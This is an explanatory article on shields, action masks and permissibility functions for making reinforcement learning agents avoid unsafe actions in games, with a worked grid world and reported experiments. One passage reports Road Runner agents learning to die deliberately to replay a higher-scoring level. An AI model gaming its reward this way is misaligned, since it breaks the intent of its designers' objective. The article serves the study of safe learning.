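# Shields and Permissibility Functions for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games

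## Why learning agents take unsafe actions, and what blocking them means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It has produced strong players of Go and Atari video games, and engineers also apply it to robots and cars. Some of the actions an agent tries are bad, so during training it crashes, falls or loses, often thousands of times. A shield is a component that stops the agent from taking certain actions, both during training and afterwards. A permissibility function is a related component that marks each action in a state as worth trying or ruled out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields for learning agents from the study of reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Permissibility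 appeared a year later as a way to speed up training, and *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) extended it to safety.

### A small grid world

A toy game makes the vocabulary concrete. The board has five columns and four rows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | | | opponent | | |
| Row 3 | | | opponent's beat | | |
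| Row 2 | | | opponent's beat | | |
| Row 1 | start | | pit | | goal |

The agent starts at (1,1), written as (column, row), and has to reach the goal at (5,1). A pit at (3,1) lies between them, and an opponent patrols the three cells above the pit. At each step, the agent first moves one cell north, south, east or west, or waits. The opponent then moves up, moves down or stays, each with probability one third, but it stays where it is if the move would take it outside those three cells. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one play of the game. Falling into the pit or sharing a cell with the opponent gives a reward of −1 and also ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.01.

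This game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's world. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. A state here is the position of both pieces, which gives 20 × 3 = 60 combinations. The unsafe states are those with the agent in the pit or in the opponent's cell. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

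$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the opponent leaves row 2 clear at the right moment, the agent can go north once, east four times and south once. Without discounting, that route returns 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, and at the outset it has none of the information in the table above.

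### Why the first fall comes before the lesson

Q-learning, the simplest of the common algorithms, keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$: the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

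$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent is at (2,1), just west of the pit, and has never reached the goal. It tries west, and that entry falls to −0.005 because the step's reward is −0.01. The entries for waiting, going north and bumping into the southern wall fall by the same amount when it tries them. The entry for east is still 0, which is now the highest in the row, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry walks into the pit. The entry for east drops to −0.5 only after that happens.

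So the agent can fall into the pit even without acting randomly. Real training adds random actions as well. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. This randomness is called exploration, and it is there because an untried action might turn out to be the best. At (2,1), a random action has a one in five chance of leading into the pit. One fall also doesn't teach an agent that learns with a table to avoid the pit altogether. Three cells border the pit, and when the state includes the opponent's position, eight separate table entries lead into it. Experience with one entry doesn't change the others.

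Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that does not learn to predict what its actions lead to) avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the same argument about random exploration in high-risk environments. An agent can therefore avoid its first fall into a pit only if information about the pit comes from something other than its own rewards, such as a rulebook, a simulator or a person watching.

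Larger games have too many states for a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates $Q$ from the state, such as the pixels on the screen, and trains on past steps sampled from a store called the replay buffer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs the probability of each action. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits how far each update can shift the policy. A network can generalise, so falling into the pit from one side may also lower the estimate on the other side.

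An agent can also forget what it has learned about avoiding catastrophes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, described how this happens in a DQN. As the policy improves, catastrophes become rare in the recent data. Once the replay buffer has dropped them, training no longer keeps the value estimates for the actions that caused them low, and the policy can drift back towards those actions. They found the effect even in a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions.

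### Penalties, cost limits and blocking

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the remedies for unsafe actions into shaping the reward, constraining a separate cost function, and blocking those actions at run time.

Shaping the reward usually means adding a penalty, and the grid world already has one for collisions. But an agent that maximises return will still risk a collision when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Near the goal, a collision changes the expected return from about 1 to −1, a loss of about 2, while each step reduces the return by 0.01. The best policy therefore accepts a collision risk of up to about 0.5 percent to save one step. A penalty of 10 lowers that limit to roughly 0.1 percent. Könighofer and colleagues show the effect in a grid world where a drone delivers a package in gusty wind. The unshielded agent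 settled on the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Sometimes the unsafe outcome itself leads to more reward. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they can replay part of the first level, where they score more than on the second.

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty would stop agents from causing catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the best score their agents ever reached, so that no such score could offset a catastrophe. They could not do this in Space Invaders, where their algorithm clipped all rewards to plus or minus 1. Catastrophes became far rarer than with agents that had no oversight, which caused ten thousand or more in each game, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three. In Pong, a trained agent still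 attempted the forbidden move in about 1.2 percent of episodes. It never did so when the researchers switched off further learning and had it always choose the most probable action. When it always chose the most probable action but kept learning, the rate was 7.9 percent. This suggests that forgetting during continued training, much as Lipton and colleagues had described, explains the attempts better than random action choice does.

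Lipton and colleagues proposed a penalty that starts before a catastrophe happens. A second network estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, and the learning update subtracts λ times that estimate. They proved that if the best policy enters the zone near a catastrophe with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change lowers average return by at most λε. The penalty therefore has little effect on return where good play stays far from danger, but the guarantee weakens where the best policy often comes close to it.

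A cost limit separates safety from the reward. In a constrained MDP, as *Safety Modulation* (2025) describes it, each step has both a reward and a cost, which is 1 when a violation occurs. The agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a threshold $d$. An episode of the grid world ends at its first violation, so without discounting the expected total cost is the probability of a violation, and $d$ = 0.05 allows a policy that fails in one episode out of twenty. The designer no longer has to guess how many steps a collision should count for in the reward. But the limit applies only to the average, and *SHAPO* (2026) draws attention to policies that have a low expected cost and still produce an occasional episode with very high cost. In a game where violations can accumulate within one episode, a hundred violations in one episode and none in the next ninety-nine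 average one per episode.

Safe exploration requires the limit to hold during training as well as in the finished policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which works with constrained MDPs, attributes the difficulty to having to keep the agent safe in every training episode, even though poor performance is tolerable while it learns. If only the finished policy respects the limit, the agent can still fall into a pit while learning to avoid it.

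If the agent at (2,1) chooses east, blocking stops the move before the agent falls into the pit. This works in every episode, even if the network has forgotten what it learned earlier. But someone has to supply the knowledge that east is bad, and the protection is only as good as that knowledge. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model of the world, so if the model omits the pit, the shield won't stop the agent from walking into it. The agent also still has to find the goal by trial and error, as Politowicz and colleagues stress. Designers can combine the remedies, for example by blocking an action and penalising the attempt.

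### Shields and permissibility functions

The permitted set is the set of actions that the constraint allows in a given state. If the agent is at (2,2) and the opponent is at (3,3), going east would take the agent to (3,2), where the opponent may step down onto it. A shield that tolerates no risk blocks east and permits north, south, west and waiting. The risk of going east is exactly one third, since an agent that survives the opponent's next move can leave column 3 at once. A shield with a threshold of one third or more would therefore allow it. If the opponent were at (3,4) instead, both shields would allow east.

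A pre-shield gives the agent the set of permitted actions before it chooses, which Alshiekh and colleagues called preemptive shielding. In software this set is usually an action mask, here a yes-or-no value for each of the five actions, and both DQN and PPO have versions that accept one. A post-shield, originally called a post-posed shield, lets the agent choose among all five actions, then checks the choice and replaces it with a backup action if it is not permitted. In the example, the backup could be to wait. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the designer must decide which action gets the credit or blame for the reward that follows.

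Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to enforce the safety rule and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if that action could endanger safety. Without the second requirement, the problem is trivial. In the grid world, for example, a shield that permits only waiting prevents every fall and collision, but the agent never leaves the start.

A shield sometimes has to act well before an accident. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Past a certain point the car is in a dangerous state, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but can no longer stay safe to the required standard. The grid world as described has no dangerous states, because an agent in column 3 can always step out sideways on its next move. Adding momentum or slippery ground would create them.

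A permissibility function can rule out more actions than a shield of this kind. In the definition that Politowicz and colleagues adopt from the earlier work, an action is non-permissible if it cannot lead to the optimal expected return, and every action not known to be non-permissible counts as permissible. For example, going west from column 5 is safe, but it leads away from the goal and can never be part of the best route, so a permissibility function may block it even though a safety shield would not. Their extension also makes unsafe actions non-permissible, so one check excludes both kinds of action and the agent has less to explore. However, if the designer is wrong about what is optimal, the function can remove the best route and permanently limit the agent to safe but worse ones.

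### Why the experiments use games

A crash in a game harms nobody. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers do not care if their Atari agents die millions of times while mastering a game. Researchers can therefore train an unshielded baseline, the same algorithm without the constraint, and let it crash freely. They need this baseline to measure the shield's effect. Games also make it practical to run many episodes. The drone demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues ran for 120,000 and 400,000 time steps, and the published curves average five runs of each setting.

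The rules of a game are often known exactly, which is rare for a road or a warehouse. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and patrolling adversaries. Software generates the shield's model directly from the game's definition, so the model matches the game by construction. This makes shields look somewhat better than they might elsewhere, because the results show what a shield achieves with a correct model, not how often a model of a messier environment would be correct. Shielding a game also requires an agreed definition of harm. Losing a life is an obvious candidate, but for Pong, Saunders and colleagues had to invent a catastrophe, which was the paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen.

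Experimenters compare shielded and unshielded agents on three outcomes. Reward growth is how quickly the return rises during training and where it levels off. Violations are recorded breaches of the safety rule, such as collisions. They need a separate count because an agent can earn a good return despite them. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grids, a path beside lava with slippery tiles, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. Stability of learning is whether the agent keeps its gains and whether repeated runs of the same set-up reach similar results. Stability is hard to judge from the score. After the 2017 Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

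## How a blocked action enters the learning update

When a shield blocks an action, the agent never sees what that action would have led to. In the small grid world, an agent blocked from going east at (2,1) never receives the −1 that would lower its estimate for that move. The learning algorithm still has to record something for the step. The designer's choice of what to record affects how quickly the agent learns, and matters a great deal if someone later removes the shield. We assume for now that the designer already has a correct permitted set for every state.

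### Masking and the policy gradient

A pre-shield leaves the agent to choose among the permitted actions. Say a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. The mask sets the first probability to 0 and divides the other two by their sum of 0.5, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. In software, the mask acts slightly earlier, on the raw scores, or logits, that the network outputs for each action. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

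$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Programmers replace the logit of a blocked action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Softmax then gives that action a probability of practically zero and rescales the probabilities of the other actions.

The mask changes the update as well as the choice. PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. After the agent takes an action $a$, the simplest of these methods moves each logit $l_i$ in proportion to

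$$G\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a_i = a] - \pi(a_i)\big)$$

where $G$ is the return that followed, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. Suppose the agent takes the second action and the return is 1. Without a mask, the three logits would move by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2 (times the learning rate). With the mask, they move by 0, +0.4 and −0.4. The blocked action drops out of the update altogether. Its logit can still drift, because all states share the network's parameters, but nothing that happens in this state pushes it up or down.

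Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the masked update is a correct policy gradient. In each state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy, which is the policy the agent follows. An easy mistake in code is to draw actions from the masked probabilities (0.6 and 0.4) but compute the update from the unmasked ones (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking.

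In Q-learning and DQN, the mask has to restrict the agent's choice of action, and it should also restrict the term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in the update to actions that the shield permits in $s'$. The agent never goes east from (2,1), so the Q-value for that move stays at its starting value of 0. If the maximum included that value, then whenever every permitted move from (2,1) had a negative Q-value, the updates for neighbouring cells would use the 0 as though the agent could still obtain it.

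### Masks against penalties in microRTS

The best-known test of masking comes from microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Masks in strategy games usually remove actions that the rules make invalid, such as an order to a unit that does not exist. An invalid order wastes a turn but does no harm, so these experiments provide evidence about learning speed and very little about violations. However, the learning update is the same whether the mask removes an invalid action or an unsafe one.

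Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps to harvest resources, with a reward of 1 for each resource a worker collected and another 1 for bringing it to base. An action had eight parts, including which unit to command and which to attack. Usually only two units could carry out an order, so a randomly chosen unit was valid 12.5 percent of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.35 percent on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the attack target. The alternative to masking was a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes, across four runs.

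| Map | Masking | Naive masking | Best of the four penalties | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.1 percent of training on every map and reached a return of 40 after 9 to 18 percent. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there a penalty of 1 left the agent with no return. Agents with that penalty stopped issuing invalid orders on most maps, but Huang and Ontañón suggest that it also discouraged them from exploring.

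Under naive masking, the agent's policy changed far more from one update to the next than under correct masking, and on the largest map the agent needed 49 percent of training to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 percent under correct masking. This makes naive masking a poor choice for an experimenter who cares about stable learning, even though its results in the table are good and the agent learned to cross to the other side of the smallest map for extra resources.

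These are results from 2020, and for some years nobody had a good account of why learning without a mask goes so badly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trace it to the parameters that a network shares between states. They give the example of a corridor with a staircase at the end, where the action "descend" does something only on the staircase. Every step along the corridor teaches the agent that descending is useless. The network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, so the probability of descending also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there. For policies whose logits are linear in shared features, they proved that after $T$ updates this probability is at most

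$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update so far. The proof assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one and that the features of the two kinds of state overlap.

Experiments in Craftax, a survival and dungeon game with 43 actions, showed the effect. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained between roughly 0.5 and 1. The mask sets the gradient for descending to zero in the corridor, where that action is blocked, so updates from the corridor no longer push the agent away from descending at staircases.

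The same thing could happen with safety penalties. In the grid world, moving east is fatal at (2,1), but the goal also lies generally to the east. A network that learns to strongly avoid going east beside the pit may also become less likely to choose east in cells where it is the right move.

### Crediting a corrected action

With a post-shield, the outcome of a step may belong to an action that the agent did not choose. Suppose the agent at (2,1) proposes east and the shield sends it north to (2,2). Larger numbers than the grid world's own make the arithmetic easier to follow. All entries for (2,1) are 0, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, the step's reward is −1, and the highest entry at (2,2) is 10. An action that gets credit for this outcome moves to

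$$0 + 0.5\,(-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0) = 4$$

The designer can instead punish the proposal with −100 and treat that as its whole outcome, with no next state to look forward to. Its entry then moves to

$$0 + 0.5\,(-100 - 0) = -50$$

The table shows the entries after one such step.

| Update rule | North (executed) | East (proposed) | Highest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the executed action | 4 | 0 | north |
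| Credit the proposed action | 0 | 4 | east |
| Credit the executed action and punish the proposed one | 4 | −50 | north |

If someone removes the shield at this point and each agent takes the action with the highest entry, only the agent that credited its proposal walks into the pit. That agent learned correctly for the shielded game, where proposing east at (2,1) moves it north. With more visits, its entry for east will approach 8, which is the true value of that proposal while the shield is on but badly wrong once the shield is removed.

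An agent that credits only the executed action avoids the pit here because north has risen above 0, but its entry for east has not changed. With the grid world's original rewards, east soon becomes the highest entry again if the agent has not yet found the goal, and the agent keeps proposing it. If the backup action is to wait, the agent stands still until a random action moves it. If the shield is gone, the agent falls into the pit. Penalizing the proposed action prevents this, as does leaving blocked actions out of the comparison, which amounts to masking.

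Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward that followed. For the rejected action, they consider either a punishment or the same reward. In the example, the same reward would put both north and east at 4, so an unshielded agent would choose between them arbitrarily. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in either case. Even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids all unsafe actions, for instance because the agent may never have proposed some of them.

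In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield executed, since a post-shield can otherwise break the link between actions and rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends that the critic, the network that estimates returns, learn from the executed action. This works well for Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent's policy didn't choose, but less well for PPO, whose update assumes that the agent drew each recorded action from its own policy. For example, if the policy gives north a probability of 0.1 and the shield keeps replacing east with north, north appears in the data much more often than the policy would choose it. Pranger and Könighofer note that a post-shield works with every algorithm but may bias the learning signal.

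Experiments on punishing rejected actions have produced mixed results. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested several rules in a 15×9 grid world where a robot had to visit two regions in order while an opponent circled the centre. In one version, the agent ranked three actions and the shield executed the first safe one. The rejected actions were also updated, so a single step could change up to four entries. The agent that ranked three actions and gave the rejected ones the ordinary reward found the best path, while agents that proposed one action at a time or received punishments found worse ones. In a second grid world, measuring 9×9, however, a ranking agent with punishments reached the highest reward.

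Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) got better results from punishment outside games. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they used five learning algorithms to train agents to balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor, and found that subtracting a penalty each time the safety check intervened improved training. The difference may arise because an agent in a balancing task earns most by staying well away from the unsafe region, which also avoids the penalty, whereas the best path through a maze may run right beside the danger.

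### Why learning still converges

Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values in any finite MDP, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a fixed shield and an MDP together form another MDP, so the convergence proof applies to the combined MDP even though the agent no longer controls what it does.

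For a pre-shield, the new MDP has the same transition probabilities and fewer actions. For a post-shield, all the actions remain, but a blocked action takes on the consequences of its replacement. If $\sigma(s,a)$ is the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes $a$, the new transition probabilities are

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \sigma(s,a))$$

In the example, going east from (2,1) now leads to (2,2), and Q-learning can learn from this transition without any information about its cause. The shield may even pick the backup action at random, as long as the probabilities stay constant.

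The argument also holds with a fixed punishment, which only changes the rewards of the new MDP. The best behaviour stays the same because the agent can get the same outcome as a blocked proposal, without the punishment, by proposing the backup action itself. By this reasoning, the worse paths in the 15×9 grid come from unfinished learning, since the published curves cover only 100 episodes. Given enough time, those agents should also have found the best permitted path.

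The agent must observe everything that the shield's decision depends on. In the 9×9 grid, the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. A shield for this rule has to count those steps, so it may permit staying in a cell at one step and block it at the next. If the agent observes only its position, the same action in the same apparent state has different results, and the process it observes is no longer an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add the shield's internal state to the agent's observations. The small grid world does not need this, because the permitted set there depends only on the positions of the two pieces.

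The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which is sometimes as good as the best unrestricted policy. In the small grid world, for example, every move carries a collision risk of zero, one third or one. Even one third is far more risk than the best unrestricted policy would accept to save a few steps, so a shield that tolerates no risk blocks only moves that this policy would avoid anyway. In other games, the best unrestricted policy uses moves that the shield blocks, and more training will not let the shielded agent match it.

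The argument also fails if the shield changes over time, as Könighofer and colleagues point out. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adapts to new data while the agent is learning. Each change gives the agent a slightly different MDP, and some of its Q-table entries still describe the old one. If the changes eventually stop, Q-learning can still converge from that point on. The argument carries over only the guarantees that an algorithm already had, so it shows less than it seems to for agents that use neural networks. DQN, for example, has no general proof of convergence with or without a shield.

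### Shielded learning when the agent cannot see everything

Whether shielding helps a network learn in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) ran one of the more thorough tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using games where the agent sees only part of the state. For example, it might see other robots only when they are within two cells. Such games are usually modeled as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself.

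Their shield tracks the set of states the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far, which they call the belief support. The shield permits an action only if, whatever the true state is, the agent can still avoid every unsafe state and reach its goal with probability one afterwards. It therefore blocks dead ends as well as collisions. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds.

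There were six grid worlds:

- Refuel: a rover has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- Obstacle: the agent moves through a maze of fixed traps, unsure of where it started and how far each move takes it.
- Avoid: the agent has to reach the opposite corner without getting close to patrolling robots.
- Evade: the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and can scan the whole grid instead of moving.
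- Intercept: the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid.
- Rocks: the agent has to collect a valuable rock, deliver it and leave dangerous ones alone.

Carr and colleagues used five learning algorithms. The main results come from REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which they trained for 5,000 episodes. They also trained DQN, double DQN, PPO, and a version of soft actor-critic with memory, for 100,000 steps each. The shield was an action mask. Each agent learned with or without it, and received either the plain observation or the belief support as input. This design separates the benefit of blocking from the benefit of better information.

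Shielding generally made REINFORCE learn faster and often brought it to a higher reward, partly because of what happens early in training, when actions are close to random. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal by chance after about 47 steps. Rewards in these games come almost entirely at the end, so an agent that survives is far more likely to reach a reward worth learning from. In Avoid, agents without the extra knowledge learned to sit in a corner that the patrols never reached, which earned an average reward of −100, while the best policy earns 991.

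The exception was Evade, where the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1 percent to only 8 percent and barely improved the trained agent's performance. The shield rarely restricts the agent in this game, and the collisions it prevents are unlikely even without it. Results also depended on the algorithm. In Intercept, the shield also helped the algorithms that update step by step, but DQN and double DQN still had trouble reaching the best policy.

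Blocking actions helped more than giving the agent better information. In one test in Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the belief support and the shield's mask as inputs, but left it free to ignore the mask. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. An unshielded agent that receives the mask still has to learn from crashes that the mask matters.

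The gains also depend on how hard the game is. When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six games, with or without a shield. In Refuel, a shielded agent could do worse than an unshielded one. The rover's movements are uncertain, and the shield makes it turn back and recharge whenever it might get stranded, so it may need several attempts to get across. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal. An unshielded rover risked running out of energy and in many episodes reached the goal in under 13 steps. The difference faded with longer episodes.

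### What remains when the shield is gone

A masked agent receives no updates about an action in the states where the shield blocks it, so there is little reason to expect the agent to avoid that action without the shield. Results from microRTS partly support this. When Huang and Ontañón tested their masked agents without the mask, returns fell from 40 to about 17 on the two larger maps, and the agents picked an invalid unit at least 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than agents trained with penalties, which had hardly learned to harvest.

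Carr and colleagues tested removing the shield during training, which gives the agent a chance to adapt. After 1,000 episodes with the shield, they either switched it off at once or faded it out, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. They counted REINFORCE agents' violations and averaged them over the six games. The caption labels the numbers as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes.

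| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents that lost the shield all at once had no violations in their first 1,000 episodes and 1,867 in the remaining 4,000. That is a violation in 47 percent of the later episodes, compared with 63 percent for agents that never had a shield, so training with the shield had taught the agents surprisingly little about safety. They had learned the task, though, and their reward stayed above that of the unshielded baseline. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the agents having already experienced the reward at the goal.

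Fading the shield out worked much better, and the reward stayed close to that of agents with a permanent shield. The violation count during learning was low partly because the shield still blocked some actions as it faded. The five violations after learning are better evidence that the agents had learned the safety rule themselves. They probably learned it because the shield occasionally let a bad action through, and the agent then received the negative reward that masking had withheld, at a time when it already had a good policy to fall back on. The agent therefore learned the rule by breaking it, if only a few dozen times, so fading is not an option where a single violation is unacceptable.

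In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues removed masks from agents that had trained with them throughout, and the result was much worse than in microRTS. They used Craftax, its simpler predecessor Craftax-Classic, and a MiniHack dungeon corridor with closed doors. They defined a valid action as one that is both possible and safe, so the masks also excluded moves such as stepping into lava. The table shows average returns in Craftax for PPO with three kinds of network, over four runs of 10,240 test episodes each.

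| Network | Trained and tested without mask | Trained with mask, tested with it | Trained with mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 |
| Hybrid with transformer | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 |

In the MiniHack corridor, every method came close to the maximum return of 1 while the mask was on, but the masked agents dropped to between 0.1 and 0.3 without it. The mask in microRTS covered only two of the eight parts of an action, so the agent had to learn the other six itself. This may be why it kept more of its ability when the mask was removed.

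Zabounidis and colleagues compared a network's internal activity in states where an action was valid with its activity in states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation between the two was about 0.8 or higher throughout training. The network hardly distinguished between the two kinds of state because its training had not required it to. The zero gradient that stops a useful action from being suppressed also keeps the agent from learning to recognize states where the action is invalid.

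One remedy is to train the network, while the agent learns with the true mask, to predict whether the mask will allow each action. This training uses an additional output for each action and gives more weight to the mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour most. When the true mask is no longer available, the predictions replace it. In Craftax, this hybrid network achieved a return of 43.2 without the true mask, compared with −0.9 for an agent trained with masking alone and 43.9 for one that had never used a mask. The extra training also raised the return from 45.6 to 48.8 when the true mask stayed on.

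Under this scheme, the agent still depends on a mask, but it now computes the mask itself. Its predictions were about 99 percent accurate, which is enough when a mistake wastes a turn but much less reassuring when a mistake could send the agent into a pit. The experiment measured returns and did not count unsafe outcomes separately. It also required correct labels throughout training, and the games supplied their state in symbolic form instead of pixels. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds that in partially observable games, an agent that continues to explore after training may still violate the safety rule, which is another reason to keep the original shield on.

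## Permissibility functions written by hand

So far, we have assumed a correct permitted set. The most direct way to get one is to have someone who knows the game write rules for when an action is a mistake. One rule in *Don't do it* (2022) forbids actions that would make the agent hit a nearby object. If the agent chooses to go up and that would break the rule, the program sends it down instead. A rule like this needs no computation before training.

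### Judging an action before or after it happens

Mazumder, Liu and colleagues developed the original permissibility functions of 2018, which rule out actions that cannot lead to the best return, with self-driving cars as the application. A later version of the work, *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes two types of permissibility. A Type 1 function judges an action after the agent has taken it and reached a new state:

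$$f_1(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

A value of 1 means permissible and 0 means non-permissible. A Type 2 function gives its verdict before the agent acts, so it has only the state and the action to go on:

$$f_2(s_t, a_t) \in \{0, 1\}$$

In a driving game, for example, a Type 1 function could compare the car's distance from the centre of the lane before and after a turn, and mark the turn as non-permissible if the distance increased. This function can be written without knowing how the steering works, but a Type 2 function requires that knowledge because it has to rule out the turn before the car makes it.

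Mazumder and colleagues used this knowledge in two deep reinforcement learning algorithms to guide which actions the agent explored in each state, and training became markedly faster. With a Type 2 function, the agent can skip a non-permissible action. A Type 1 function gives its result only after the agent has acted, but each result is a labelled example, and a classifier trained on enough of them can predict whether similar actions are permissible. Politowicz and colleagues mention this kind of supervised learning as a possible way to build shields automatically.

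A single bad turn matters little when the only aim is speed, but it may cause an accident. Politowicz and colleagues aim for safety, so they use only Type 2 functions.

A plausible rule can also be badly wrong. Suppose the designer of the small grid world marks as non-permissible any move that takes the agent farther from the goal. The start and the goal are both in row 1, with the pit between them, so every route has to go north at least once, which takes the agent one cell farther from the goal. The rule therefore blocks every route, and the agent can't reach the goal however long it trains.

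### Adding unsafe actions to the blocked set

The 2024 extension to safety by Politowicz and colleagues blocks the union of two sets:

$$A_{unp}(s) = A_{unsafe}(s) \cup A_{np}(s)$$

Here $A_{unsafe}(s)$ contains the unsafe actions in state $s$ and $A_{np}(s)$ the non-permissible ones. The permitted set contains the remaining actions, which are both safe and permissible. The shield is a post-shield and only has to look up whether the chosen action is in the blocked set. It doesn't need a model to predict the next state, unlike the many other shields that check whether that state is safe. Politowicz and colleagues limit their analysis to deterministic games, in which an action always has the same result in the same state. The small grid world is not deterministic, since its opponent moves at random.

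To tie safety to optimality, they also assume that every unsafe action ends the episode and earns the lowest reward in the game, and that nothing except failure earns a reward that low. They conclude that an unsafe action can never be part of the best policy, which would make the unsafe actions a subset of the non-permissible ones.

This doesn't follow if the other rewards are negative. An action that ends the episode at −1 is better than one that leads to ten more steps at −0.9 each, which add up to −9. The same would be true in the small grid world if each ordinary step cost 0.9 instead of 0.01. Walking straight into the pit takes two moves and returns −0.9 − 1 = −1.9, while the quickest route to the goal takes six moves and returns 5 × (−0.9) + 1 = −3.5. Falling into the pit would therefore be the agent's best option, even though it earns the lowest single reward in the game.

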